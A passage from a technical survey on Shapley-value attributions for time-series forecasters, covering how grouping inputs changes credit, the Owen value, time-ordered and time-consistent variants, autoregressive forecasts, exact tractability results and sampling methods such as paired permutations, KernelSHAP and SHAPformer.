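| Block: one variable on one day | 49 | which variable mattered on which day | which hour mattered |

Zhao and colleagues created synthetic data in which the target depended on one variable about nine steps into the window and on another about seventeen steps in. Using whole variables as players identified the two correct variables but not the times. Using time windows as players, as the method WindowSHAP does, could not separate the two signals, while using variable-time cells located both.

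Cells therefore suit questions about timing. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) trained a neural network to predict a stock's next price change and trade volume from earlier ones, and credited each earlier value separately. Most of the credit went to the latest few trades. They used the attributions to write a much simpler nonlinear formula, which predicted about as well as the network.

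Treating each cell as a player can also produce unrealistic inputs. A coalition might keep the load at 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. but reset 4 p.m. to its average, which makes the curve jagged. Grouping cells into larger players leaves fewer of these jumps between kept and averaged values.

### Grouping changes the answer

Grouping inputs can change their total credit. Suppose a forecaster adds 1 GW for air conditioning only when Tuesday was hot, Wednesday was hot and Wednesday is a working day. The payoff is 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so in each order the last input to enter gets all the credit. If the inputs are separate players, each enters last in two of the six orders and gets 1/3, so the two temperatures together get 2/3. If the temperatures form a single player, it enters last in one of the two possible orders and gets 1/2.

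The gap can be much larger, in either direction. Suppose the temperature is split into 24 hourly cells, and the extra demand occurs only when all 24 are high on a working day. The cells together get 24/25 of the credit, because the working-day marker enters last in only 1/25 of the orders. Now suppose one hot hour on a working day is enough. The marker gets the credit unless it enters first, so the cells together get 1/25. If the temperature is treated as one player, it gets 1/2 in both cases.

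Zhao and colleagues warn that adding up a variable's cell values does not give the value it would receive as a single player. The two can differ only when the payoff contains effects that need three or more players. If an effect needs just two, each receives half of it. A group therefore receives all of the effect if it contains both players and half if it contains one, whether its members' values are summed or the group is treated as a single player. In a linear forecaster with a fixed baseline, the forecast has no joint effects and the squared loss has only pairwise ones, so grouping leaves the totals unchanged.

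A group's credit can thus defensibly be either the sum of its members' values or its value in a game between groups. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) covers both. In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such rules, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) stress that each partition of the inputs creates a different game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. They recommend treating inputs as one player only when they form a real unit, such as measurements from the same sensor.

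### The Owen value

If the whole temperature series is a single player, Tuesday's and Wednesday's temperatures get no separate credit. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides the payoff among groups first and then divides each group's share among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this equivalently as averaging over only those orders in which the members of each group enter one after another.

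With *a* and *b* in one group, only the four orders that keep them together count: *abc*, *bac*, *cab* and *cba*. The marker *c* enters last in two of them, and *a* and *b* enter last in one each, so *a* and *b* get 1/4 each and *c* gets 1/2. The two temperatures together get 1/2, the same as when they were one player. The Owen value always gives a group the same total it would get as a single player.

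For a player $i$ in group $G$, with $m$ groups in all and $g$ members in $G$, the formula is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T}\sum_{K} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}\left[v(Q_T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup K)\right].$$

$T$ runs over all sets of other groups, $Q_T$ contains every player in those groups, and $K$ runs over the subsets of $G$ without $i$. The two fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the game between groups and one for the game within $G$. If every group has one member, the formula reduces to the Shapley value. The Winter value extends the formula to nested groups, such as hours within days within weeks.

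The widely used SHAP package applies the Owen value in a tool called PartitionExplainer, according to Chen and colleagues. Naudot and colleagues illustrate it with fraud detection, where a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN all describe the same suspicious login. The Owen value keeps a signal from gaining or losing total credit just because it occupies three columns instead of one, but someone still has to decide which columns belong together.

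### How GroupSegment-SHAP forms its blocks

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, let the data decide. They argue that the evidence a forecaster uses often consists of several variables changing together over an interval, and that cells or whole variables break such evidence up. Their method has four steps:

1. **Group the variables.** A statistic called HSIC measures how strongly each pair of variables depends on one another in the training data, including nonlinear dependence. A clustering algorithm puts strongly dependent variables in the same group. This happens once per dataset.
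2. **Cut each group's time axis.** For the input to be explained, the method tries possible cut points and compares the values before and after each one, using a statistic called MMD that is large when two samples have different distributions. If the difference is statistically significant, it cuts there and searches both parts again, subject to a minimum length.
3. **Form the blocks.** Each player is one group of variables over one of that group's own segments, so every cell belongs to exactly one player.
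4. **Compute the credit.** The method adds blocks in random orders, with training means in place of absent blocks, and averages the changes in the output.

In data on the S&P 500 share index, the first step paired trading volume with the VIX volatility index, and the dollar's exchange rate with the oil price. Both pairs make sense. The step also grouped each day's opening, lowest and closing prices but left the highest price on its own, which is harder to justify because the four prices move almost together.

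The credit given to a block cannot be traced to a single cell inside it. Kim and Park explain one forecast from around 29 April 2022, when the index fell 3.63%. The most important block, with a value of −0.009, contained two moving averages of the price over the latest seven days. The value does not show which average mattered or on which day. In the synthetic test by Zhao and colleagues, the groups could not separate the relevant variables from the rest, and the method located neither signal.

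The second step partitions each input separately, so the players also change from one forecast to the next. In Kim and Park's example from a calm market, the top block was the same two moving averages, but over ten days, with a value of −0.008. They conclude that the averages had less influence there. This is weak evidence, because the two values are close and come from different partitions.

### Orders that respect time

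Shapley's rule averages over all orders of entry, including those in which Wednesday's temperature enters before Tuesday's. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed giving each order $R$ its own weight $w(R)$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{R} w(R)\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right].$$

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Any other choice still satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but it gives up symmetry. To respect time, one gives zero weight to every order in which a later input enters before an earlier one. When the players are whole time steps, only one order is left and there is nothing to average:

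$$\phi_t = v(\{1,\dots,t\}) - v(\{1,\dots,t-1\}).$$

Each step gets credit for what it adds to everything before it.

Adding inputs in time order can change how credit is split between duplicated inputs. In the earlier example, the forecaster used $x_1$ and ignored its exact copy $x_2$. Under conditional replacement, whichever input entered first got all the credit, so each got 1/2 on average. If $x_2$ is the earlier reading, it now always enters first and gets all the credit, while $x_1$, the only input the forecaster uses, gets zero.

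Frye and colleagues consider this a merit. They argue that if an earlier value fully determines a later one, one may well want to credit the earlier one. The time-ordered values are also easy to interpret when the payoff is accuracy, because their sum up to step $t$ is the accuracy available from the data up to $t$. Frye and colleagues tested this with a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 steps. The running total closely tracked the accuracy of separate models, each trained only on the steps up to $t$. After 25 steps the values had fallen by a factor of about 100, so the rest of the recording added little accuracy.

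This is useful for someone who wants to know how early a forecast could have been made, but it does not mean that the first 25 steps are special. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so the reverse order would presumably have concentrated the credit in the last steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread credit over the whole second, but this difference cannot be attributed to the time order alone, because those values used marginal replacement while the paper assumes conditional replacement for its own.

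The rule is a poor choice for debugging, for the same reason that conditional replacement is. Jullum and colleagues report another objection, from Heskes and colleagues, that it skews credit towards root causes. In their bike-rental example, where season enters before weather, the season often gets large values and the temperature gets values near zero, although the ordinary rule gives the temperature more credit than the season. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that the rule becomes sensitive to intermediate variables when the outcome causes the inputs, as an illness causes symptoms.

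Time order also doesn't always match causal order. A forecaster may take next Thursday's holiday marker as an input. The calendar fixed that marker long before this week's load occurred, but time order adds it after the load. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel the benefits, and ask users to have an expert check those assumptions. On the other hand, using fewer orders can reduce the computation. According to *Beyond Shapley* (2026), exact asymmetric values are feasible in some settings where exact ordinary ones are intractable.

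Amazon's commercial tool for explaining models, SageMaker Clarify, uses asymmetric Shapley values. According to AWS's *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, users can add time steps in chronological order, in reverse, or in both directions. "Timewise" explanations credit whole time steps. "Fine-grained" explanations also separate the variables, but they take more computation and support only chronological order. For a deterministic model, the forecast equals the sum of the credits plus an offset, which is the model's output with all inputs hidden.

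Clarify hides inputs by setting them to a baseline, so the time order affects credit only when inputs have a joint effect. In the duplicated-input example, the ignored copy now gets zero even if it comes first, because restoring it does not change the output. In the air-conditioning example, which does have a joint effect, chronological order gives Wednesday all the credit and reverse order gives it all to Tuesday when those two days are the players. The ordinary rule would give each day half. AWS suggests that the reverse order may suit data such as stock prices, where recent values matter most. The reverse order does favour recent steps when one step can substitute for another, but it favours the older step when both are required for the effect.

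### Time Consistent SHAP

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, account for time differently, using the theory of cooperative games played over several periods. In these games, players agree at the start how to divide the total gain, and each player's share is distributed over the periods so that no one has a reason to leave early. The paper treats each variable as a player and distributes its Shapley value for the whole window across the time steps.

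The method, Time Consistent SHAP, first computes ordinary Shapley values with whole variables as players. It then fixes the oldest time step at its observed values and computes the variables' Shapley values again for the rest of the window, then fixes the two oldest, and so on. Write $\phi(t,i)$ for variable $i$'s value when everything before step $t$ is fixed. The credit for variable $i$ at step $t$ is the amount by which its value falls when that step becomes fixed too:

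$$\beta(t,i) = \phi(t,i) - \phi(t+1,i).$$

A variable's instalments add up exactly to its whole-variable value, while its cell values may not. The method also uses far fewer coalitions, $W \cdot 2^N$ for $N$ variables and $W$ time steps, instead of $2^{WN}$ for cells.

However, this definition can assign negative credit to a cell the forecaster ignores, which makes the credits hard to interpret cell by cell. Suppose the forecast rises by 1 only if yesterday was hot and today is a working day. Temperature and the working-day marker each start with a Shapley value of 1/2. Once yesterday's inputs are fixed, today's marker alone decides the outcome, so the marker's Shapley value rises to 1. The marker's credit for yesterday is therefore 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, even though the forecaster ignores whether yesterday was a working day.

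Villani and colleagues found that the results on household electricity data differed strikingly from ordinary cell-level values. They had no correct answer to compare with, and they did not determine which method works better or when.

### When the model's own forecasts become inputs

Some forecasters predict a whole week in one run. An autoregressive forecaster instead predicts one step, then uses that prediction as if it were an observation to predict the next, much as a language model continues from words it has just generated. We can either treat the intermediate predictions as players, which receive credit, or not.

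Take a forecaster that computes

$$\hat y_1 = 0.5\,y_t + 0.3\,y_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_2 = 0.5\,\hat y_1 + 0.3\,y_t.$$

Both observations are 10 and the baseline is 0, so $\hat y_1 = 8$ and $\hat y_2 = 7$. We can rerun both steps for every coalition. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\hat y_2 = 0.55\,y_t + 0.15\,y_{t-1}$, so $y_t$ gets 5.5 and $y_{t-1}$ gets 1.5. Alternatively, we can run only the second step and treat $\hat y_1 = 8$ as a separate input.

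| Credit for $\hat y_2 = 7$ | $y_t$ | $y_{t-1}$ | $\hat y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat y_1$ recomputed for each coalition | 5.5 | 1.5 | not a player |
| $\hat y_1$ held fixed as an input | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Recomputing $\hat y_1$ shows which observations led to the two-step forecast, while holding it fixed shows what the model's second run responded to. The second run does not use $y_{t-1}$ as an input, so a credit of zero is correct for that run. But the zero would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the observation mattered, because raising $y_{t-1}$ by 1 raises the two-step forecast by 0.15.

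The difference grows with the horizon. The third forecast is $0.5\,\hat y_2 + 0.3\,\hat y_1 = 5.9$, and both of its inputs are earlier forecasts. Holding those forecasts fixed gives them all the credit. Recomputing them instead gives $y_t$ a credit of 4.25 and $y_{t-1}$ a credit of 1.65. Fixed attributions are still useful for checking how much a forecaster depends on its own earlier predictions, where an early error could carry forward.

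In this linear case, one can convert the second row of the table into the first. $y_t$ contributes 5 to the forecast $\hat y_1$ and $y_{t-1}$ contributes 3, so the forecast's credit of 4 splits into 2.5 and 1.5. Adding these to the direct credits gives 5.5 and 1.5, as in the first row. For nonlinear models, this conversion can fail. If the second step returned only the amount by which $\hat y_1$ exceeds 3, which is 5, recomputation would give 3.5 and 1.5, while splitting the credit 5 to 3 would give about 3.1 and 1.9.

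### Closed forms and *shapr*

Linear autoregressive models need no sampling at all. For the model $\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha + \sum_{w=1}^{W} \beta_w\, y_{t+1-w}$, each past value's credit is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, as in any linear forecaster:

$$\phi_w = \beta_w\,(y_{t+1-w} - b_w),$$

where $b_w$ is the baseline. Villani and colleagues prove this result, and the same reasoning covers linear models with several variables. For a forecast $h$ steps ahead with recomputation, one replaces $\beta_w$ with the coefficient that results from substituting each forecast into the next. These coefficients are the first row of $A^h$, where

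$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

for the example above. The first row of $A^2$ is (0.55, 0.15), and that of $A^3$ is (0.425, 0.165).

Villani and colleagues also give formulas for models with moving-average terms, which depend on past shocks (the differences between observations and their forecasts) as well as past values. These formulas are doubtful because the derivation replaces each shock with the difference between an observation and the previous one.

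The closed form assumes that absent values take a fixed baseline or are drawn independently of the kept ones. It doesn't hold under conditional replacement, because keeping one past value changes the fill-ins for the others. *shapr*, the software by Jullum and colleagues, is designed for conditional replacement and has a separate function for forecasts. It treats a forecast of $h$ steps as a single function with $h$ outputs, whose inputs are the observed past values and any outside variables. Intermediate forecasts are never players, so only these inputs receive credit. By default, all past values of a variable form one player, but the user can separate them.

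Jullum and colleagues fit a model with two past values to daily temperatures and explain forecasts one to three days ahead. The mean temperature is 15.3 degrees. For the first day, the latest value lowers the forecast by 5.98 degrees and the value before it by 4.67. By the third day, these effects shrink to 5.28 and 4.10 as the forecast moves back towards the mean. A second example adds wind speed and groups each variable's past values. The wind's credit doubles from −1.05 on the first day to −2.11 on the second, while the temperature's barely changes, from −8.90 to −8.59, a difference that a single score per variable for the whole forecast would hide.

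## The cost of computing the attributions

Shapley's formula uses the payoff of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. The three players in the Thursday load example needed eight payoffs. The weather forecaster that Zhao and colleagues explain takes 24 hourly steps of 14 variables as input, so if each variable at each hour is a player, there are $2^{336}$ coalitions, or about $10^{101}$. A longer forecast horizon adds almost no computation, because each run of the model returns the whole forecast and the same runs can be used for every future hour.

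### When exact values are feasible

Some models have enough structure to make the full enumeration unnecessary. A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for the problems called hard below, and most researchers believe that none exists. The results below all take the model's output as the payoff and assume that each input has finitely many possible values.

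The simplest case is independent inputs, for which marginal and conditional replacement agree. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing exact Shapley values is then as hard as computing the model's average output, whatever the model. The values are at least as hard to compute as the average because they add up to the forecast minus the average output (the efficiency property), so anyone who has the values can work out the average.

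The other direction uses a neat trick. Suppose input $j$ takes its observed value with probability $p_j$. Raise each of these probabilities to $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ for some positive number $z$. This amounts to holding each input at its observed value with probability $z/(1+z)$ and drawing it as usual otherwise, so the new average output is a mixture of the payoffs of all coalitions:

$$\mathbb{E}_z[f] = \frac{1}{(1+z)^n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k\,V_k,$$

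where $V_k$ is the total payoff of the coalitions with $k$ players. Computing the average for $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which one can solve for the $n+1$ totals. Shapley's formula weights coalitions only by their size, so it needs nothing more than these totals, computed once with the input of interest kept and once with it absent.

The average output is easy to compute for linear models, regression trees and sums of trees, so their Shapley values are tractable too. It is hard to compute for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, even if all input values are equally likely. But the log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the inputs, so attributing the log-odds instead of the probability is easy.

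When inputs depend on one another, conditional replacement can be computationally hard even for a trivial model. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns one of its inputs unchanged, while the other inputs are noisy indicators of that input. Each coalition of indicators implies a different expected value, and there is no shortcut for summing them. They also prove that the computation is hard when the distribution is the training data itself, even though averaging the model over that data takes a single pass.

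### Exact values for sequence models

Order in time can help. A weighted automaton is a simple sequence model that reads one symbol at a time, for example a load level rounded to low, medium or high. It starts with a vector $\alpha$, multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads, and finally multiplies the result by a vector $\beta$ to get a number. With a fixed baseline, let $K_t$ be the matrix for the observed symbol at step $t$ and $B_t$ the matrix for the baseline symbol. Now multiply out

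$$\alpha^{\top}(B_1 + zK_1)(B_2 + zK_2)\cdots(B_T + zK_T)\,\beta .$$

The coefficient of $z^k$ is the total payoff of all coalitions of size $k$. For 24 steps, one chain of 24 multiplications replaces 16.8 million runs.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that Shapley values for weighted automata are tractable with a fixed baseline and with marginal replacement. This holds even when the fill-ins come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state drives the series. Conditional replacement is hard with a hidden state, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method for inputs that form a Markov chain, where each value depends only on the one before it. A gap in such a series depends only on the nearest kept values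 on either side, so the calculation can still run from one end to the other.

For recurrent neural networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and set negative ones to zero, exact Shapley values are hard to compute even with a fixed baseline. The 2025 proof builds a network that treats its inputs as voters, adds up their weighted votes, and outputs whether the total reaches a quota. An input has a positive Shapley value exactly when that voter can change the outcome of some vote, and deciding whether a voter can ever do so is a known hard problem. These networks output a yes or a no rather than a forecast, but removing the final threshold probably doesn't make the problem easy, because the difference between two ReLU units reproduces the threshold for whole-number totals.

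| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, regression trees | tractable | tractable | tractable for independent inputs, hard if the training data serve as the distribution |
| Weighted automaton | tractable | tractable | tractable for a Markov chain, hard for a hidden Markov model |
| Sigmoid network | hard | hard, even for independent inputs | hard, even for independent inputs |
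| Recurrent ReLU network with a yes-or-no output | hard | hard, even for independent inputs | hard, even for independent inputs |

More recently, researchers have looked for exceptions among neural networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) showed that many processors working in parallel can compute exact values very quickly for linear recurrent networks with marginal replacement. It also showed that exact values are tractable for networks whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1 if the width of the layers is fixed, but not if only the number of layers is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) aims for provable bounds on the exact values of neural networks.

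These results concern exact values in the worst case, so a hardness proof does not rule out a good estimate. The proofs also do not cover attributing error, since Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues leave SAGE to future work. For a linear forecaster with a fixed baseline and squared loss, the scaling rule already gives exact loss-based values with no extra computation.

### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling estimates the average over all orders from a few random ones. In TempShap, Zhao and colleagues first replace every cell with its training mean and run the model. They then restore the cells one at a time in a random order, running the model after each and recording how much the payoff changed. The payoff after restoring one cell is also the starting point for the next, so a pass over 336 cells takes 337 runs and gives every cell one estimate. They average each cell's estimates over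 several passes to get its final attribution.

This estimate is right on average for any number of passes, because every order is equally likely. It also satisfies efficiency exactly, because every pass does. The only error is random error in how the total is split, and halving it takes four times as many passes.

Users can estimate the size of this error from the spread of the sampled changes. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) sets out the theory, and in its test games with 4 and 10 players, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones. Users can therefore report a margin of error with an attribution from permutation sampling, though the margin covers only the sampling, not the choice of payoff or replacement rule.

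### Pairing each order with its reverse

A cheap improvement is to run each sampled order backwards as well. The Thursday example has six orders, which form three such pairs:

| Order, averaged with its reverse | Load | Temperature | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| load, temperature, holiday | +450 | +210 | −420 |
| load, holiday, temperature | +450 | +270 | −480 |
| temperature, load, holiday | +390 | +270 | −420 |
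| **Exact value** | **+430** | **+250** | **−440** |

In single orders, the load's credit was anywhere from 300 to 600 MW. In pairs it stays between 390 and 450.

To see why, split the payoff into effects. Any payoff can be written as

$$v(S) = \sum_{A \subseteq S} a_A,$$

where $a_A$ is the part that appears only when all the players in $A$ are present. An input's effect on its own is the same in every order. The joint effect of two inputs goes to whichever enters second. Reversing the order swaps them, so over the pair of passes each gets exactly half, which is also its Shapley share. If the payoff contains only single and two-way effects, one pair of passes therefore gives the exact answer, whichever order one happens to draw. Mayer and Wüthrich supplied a proof of this, which the documentation of the SHAP software had stated without one.

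The errors in the table come entirely from a three-way effect of 120 MW. Shapley's rule gives each input 40 MW of it. A pair of passes, one in each direction, gives 60 MW to each of the two inputs at the ends of the order and nothing to the one in the middle. The middle input's credit is always 40 MW too low, and the other two inputs' credits are each 20 MW too high.

A linear forecaster under squared loss has no effects beyond two-way ones. With a fixed baseline and $q_i$ again for the shift in the forecast from restoring input $i$,

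$$v(S) = -\Big(e_\varnothing - \sum_{i \in S} q_i\Big)^2 = -e_\varnothing^2 + \sum_{i \in S}\left(2e_\varnothing q_i - q_i^2\right) - 2\sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} q_i q_j ,$$

where $e_\varnothing$ is the error with all inputs absent. Every term involves at most two inputs. For the 336 weather cells, 674 runs thus replace $2^{336}$.

When the payoff includes joint effects of three or more inputs, pairing no longer guarantees an exact answer but can still help. Zhao and colleagues show that for a payoff consisting of a single three-way effect, the estimate from a pair has half the variance of the estimate from two independent orders. Pairing is more accurate than independent orders if the errors from the two directions tend to offset each other, and can be slightly less accurate if they do not. It also provides a rough check for these larger effects, since some must be present if several random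 pairs give different answers.

### How quickly the estimates settle

Zhao and colleagues measured the error of the cell values for the nine combinations of dataset and model in their payoff test. The table gives the typical error relative to the size of the values. The last column uses 128 independent orders, which take as much computation as 64 pairs of orders.

| Dataset | Model | 1 pair | 32 pairs | 64 pairs | 128 independent orders |
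|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Recurrent network | 22.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Weather | Transformer | 19.4% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Weather | DLinear | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Oil temperature | Recurrent network | 6.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Oil temperature | Transformer | 13.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Oil temperature | DLinear | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Exchange rates | Recurrent network | 23.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
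| Exchange rates | Transformer | 175.3% | 36.4% | 25.9% | 29.2% |
| Exchange rates | DLinear | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |

One pair gives exact attributions for the linear model, DLinear, as expected from the algebra. For most of the nonlinear models, pairing reduces the error by about half or more.

The Transformer for exchange rates was the exception, still about 26% off at 64 pairs when all the other models were within 4%. With a single pair, its error was larger than the values themselves, and pairing did slightly worse than two independent orders. Strong joint effects among many cells would produce this pattern, but Zhao and colleagues do not establish the cause. Neither the dataset nor the architecture alone would have predicted the slow convergence, since the same architecture converged quickly on the other two datasets and the other two models converged quickly on exchange rates.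 A number of passes that works for one forecaster may be far too small for another, so it is worth checking each time.

The errors in the table are approximate because the reference values are themselves estimates from 128 sampled pairs. Noise in the reference inflates the measured error at 64 pairs by a factor of about 1.2, so the Transformer's true error was probably closer to 21%. Reducing it to 4% would take roughly 28 times as many pairs, or about 1,800.

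Summaries need fewer pairs to settle than single cells do. After one pair, the average lag was off by at most a quarter of a time step in eight of the nine cases. For the exchange-rate Transformer, it was still off by 0.57 steps after 32 pairs, and repeated runs gave visibly different profiles of which past times mattered. Zhao and colleagues say that this model's fine temporal structure remains uncertain.

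### Regression instead of orders

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with the name SHAP, gets the same values by fitting a line. It treats each coalition as a data point. The explanatory variables are ones and zeros that mark which players are present, and the outcome is the payoff. The Shapley values are the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

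under the constraint that they add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With all coalitions in the sum, the answer is exact but no cheaper than before. KernelSHAP draws a sample of coalitions, with probabilities proportional to the weights in the formula, and fits the line to those. One run of the model now informs the estimates for all players at once, whereas in permutation sampling it informs at most two.

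The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 336 players, about 16% of coalitions drawn in proportion to these weights would have just one player present or just one absent. Leverage-score sampling instead draws each coalition in proportion to its leverage score, which measures how much a data point can affect a regression's fit and here equals $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. This means picking a coalition size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. Coalitions with one player present or one absent then make up only 0.6% of the draws, and the regression reweights the points to correct for the changed probabilities.

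*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) restates the guarantee for this method. For $n$ players, a number of samples only slightly more than proportional to $n$ is enough, with high probability, to fit the payoffs almost as well as the best possible line. The guarantee is weaker for a model with strong joint effects, because the best line may fit its payoffs badly and the permitted error in the attributions grows with that misfit.

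Pairing works for regression too. Each sampled coalition is used together with its complement, the coalition of all the players it leaves out. Researchers had long known that this helps a great deal, but not why. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same values as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of players. For 336 cells, it gives the same result as adding 56,280 pair terms, without having to fit them. They then added three-way terms explicitly, which improved accuracy on most of their smaller problems. The gains were modest with 60 or more players because the regression can include only a small selection of the possible terms, and 336 cells would have 6.3 million three-way terms. None of their 15 test problems was a sequence forecaster.

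Neither permutation sampling nor KernelSHAP is clearly better. In a ten-player example from Mayer and Wüthrich, paired permutation sampling had the smaller error per sample, but each sample needs 20 evaluations of the payoff, compared with two for paired KernelSHAP. After adjusting for this, KernelSHAP had the smaller error. Permutation sampling has an advantage when a forecaster adds up separate parts that use different inputs, such as a weather part and a calendar part. If the forecast is the payoff, each pass gives every part its exact total, and only the split within each part is uncertain. KernelSHAP lacks this property. I lean towards permutation sampling for forecasters for this reason and because its error is easy to estimate.

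Trained explainers shift computation to an earlier training stage. FastSHAP, for example, trains a second neural network to output Shapley values directly, so each new explanation takes one run of that network instead of hundreds of runs of the forecaster. This is worthwhile when there are many forecasts to explain. However, extra computing time when explaining a forecast cannot reduce the network's errors, so one still needs a sampling method to check a few of its outputs.

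### Fewer players

The other way to reduce computation is to merge inputs into larger players, which makes the attributions coarser. Two earlier methods for time series did this along the time axis. TimeSHAP (2021), which explains recurrent classifiers, prunes a sequence by merging its oldest events into one player when their joint influence is small. This can save a lot of computation if the model mostly uses recent events, but the joint influence can also be near zero because large positive and negative contributions cancel. WindowSHAP (2023) merges neighbouring time steps into windows. With three-hour windows, a day of hourly data has 8 players and 256 coalitions, few enough to compute every payoff.

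Grouping saves most when absent inputs take random values, because each payoff then needs many runs. Hertel and colleagues count what this means for one load forecast with 2,184 input values. The standard permutation explainer from the SHAP software adds every input in turn, over ten random orders and their reverses, and averages each payoff over 100 random fill-ins:

$$2{,}184 \times 10 \times 2 \times 100 = 4{,}368{,}000 \text{ model calls}.$$

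They then used 13 players, one for each of the seven past days of load and one for each of the other six variables. This reduces the count to 26,000.

| Method | Players | Model calls | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard permutation explainer | 2,184 inputs | 4,368,000 | 484 s |
| The same with groups | 13 groups | 26,000 | 3.5 s |
| SHAPformer | 13 groups | 8,192 | 0.6 s |

Eight minutes per explanation is tolerable for one but not for hundreds. To produce their plots, Hertel and colleagues had to cut the standard explainer from ten orders to two, which saves time but adds sampling error.

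### How SHAPformer leaves inputs out

SHAPformer saves the fill-ins as well, because its training with randomly hidden inputs lets it forecast from whatever is left. The hiding takes place inside the attention layers. An attention layer gives position $i$ a score $a_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)} .$$

Setting $a_i$ to minus infinity makes $\alpha_i$ zero, and the other weights rise so that they still add up to one. Nothing from position $i$ then reaches the output of that layer. SHAPformer uses this to leave out absent variables in an attention step that combines the variables at each hour, and absent days of load in the layers that attend across time.

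Each payoff now takes a single run, so all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ coalitions can be evaluated and there is no sampling error. Hertel and colleagues call the resulting values exact, which is true for the game they define, but the payoffs are still a network's learned estimates of what to forecast from partial inputs. The game also does not quite isolate past load, because hiding a day of load hides that day's temperature and calendar values too. Hertel and colleagues assume that this makes no real difference.

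SHAPformer needs less computation to explain forecasts but takes longer to train. In the reported timings, training on the load data took about 13 times as long as for a standard Transformer and about twice as long as for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, another explainable forecaster, partly because SHAPformer trains on only part of each example. The extra training is worthwhile for a grid operator who wants to explain every forecast, but not for someone with a single puzzling forecast.

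On synthetic data with 14 groups and larger networks, SHAPformer was slower than grouping and sampling, taking 21.9 seconds per explanation compared with 7.8. The standard explainer took 1,124 seconds. Each additional group doubles the number of coalitions, so at the speed measured on the load data, an explanation with 24 groups would take about 20 minutes. Hertel and colleagues suggest sampling the coalitions in such cases, which would make computing time grow in proportion to the number of groups but bring back the sampling error. They also suggest training other kinds of network with randomly missing inputs, since the idea does not depend on attention.

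### Timing the methods side by side

Zhao and colleagues timed several methods on one synthetic task with 24 time steps and 8 variables, using a small recurrent network and a single graphics processor.

| Method | Unit that receives a score | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapG on whole variables | variable | 5,900 | 1.3 s |
| WindowSHAP | time window | 25,000 | 0.2 s |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | block | 800 | 64.2 s |
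| PAX-TS | cell | 111,000 | 0.7 s |
| ShapG on cells | cell | 706,000 | 23.6 s |
| TempShap's permutation sampling, 3 pairs | cell | 111,000 | 0.5 s |

PAX-TS changes one cell at a time by several amounts and records how the forecast responds, so it does not compute Shapley values. ShapG considers only coalitions among each cell's neighbours in a graph of related cells. It therefore estimates the values of a different game, and more computing time would not bring its estimates to the full Shapley values.

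The number of evaluations predicts running time poorly here. A graphics processor can run a small network on thousands of inputs at once, so 111,000 evaluations took half a second. GroupSegment-SHAP needed the fewest evaluations but took the longest, because it spends most of its time measuring how the variables depend on one another. With a large forecaster, the evaluations would take far longer and that measurement would take the same time, so the order could easily reverse.

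Three pairs over 192 cells take 1,158 evaluations per forecast, so the half second covers 96 forecasts at about 5 milliseconds each. Three pairs were enough to locate the planted signals in this task, but the convergence table suggests that they would leave considerable noise in the values of single cells. Using 32 pairs would take about eleven times as many evaluations.

### What attributing the error adds

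For a single forecast, the loss payoff adds almost no computation to each run, because calculating the squared error of a coalition's forecast takes only one subtraction and one multiplication. The same runs can yield both output-based and loss-based attributions if someone stores the forecasts until the outcome is known.

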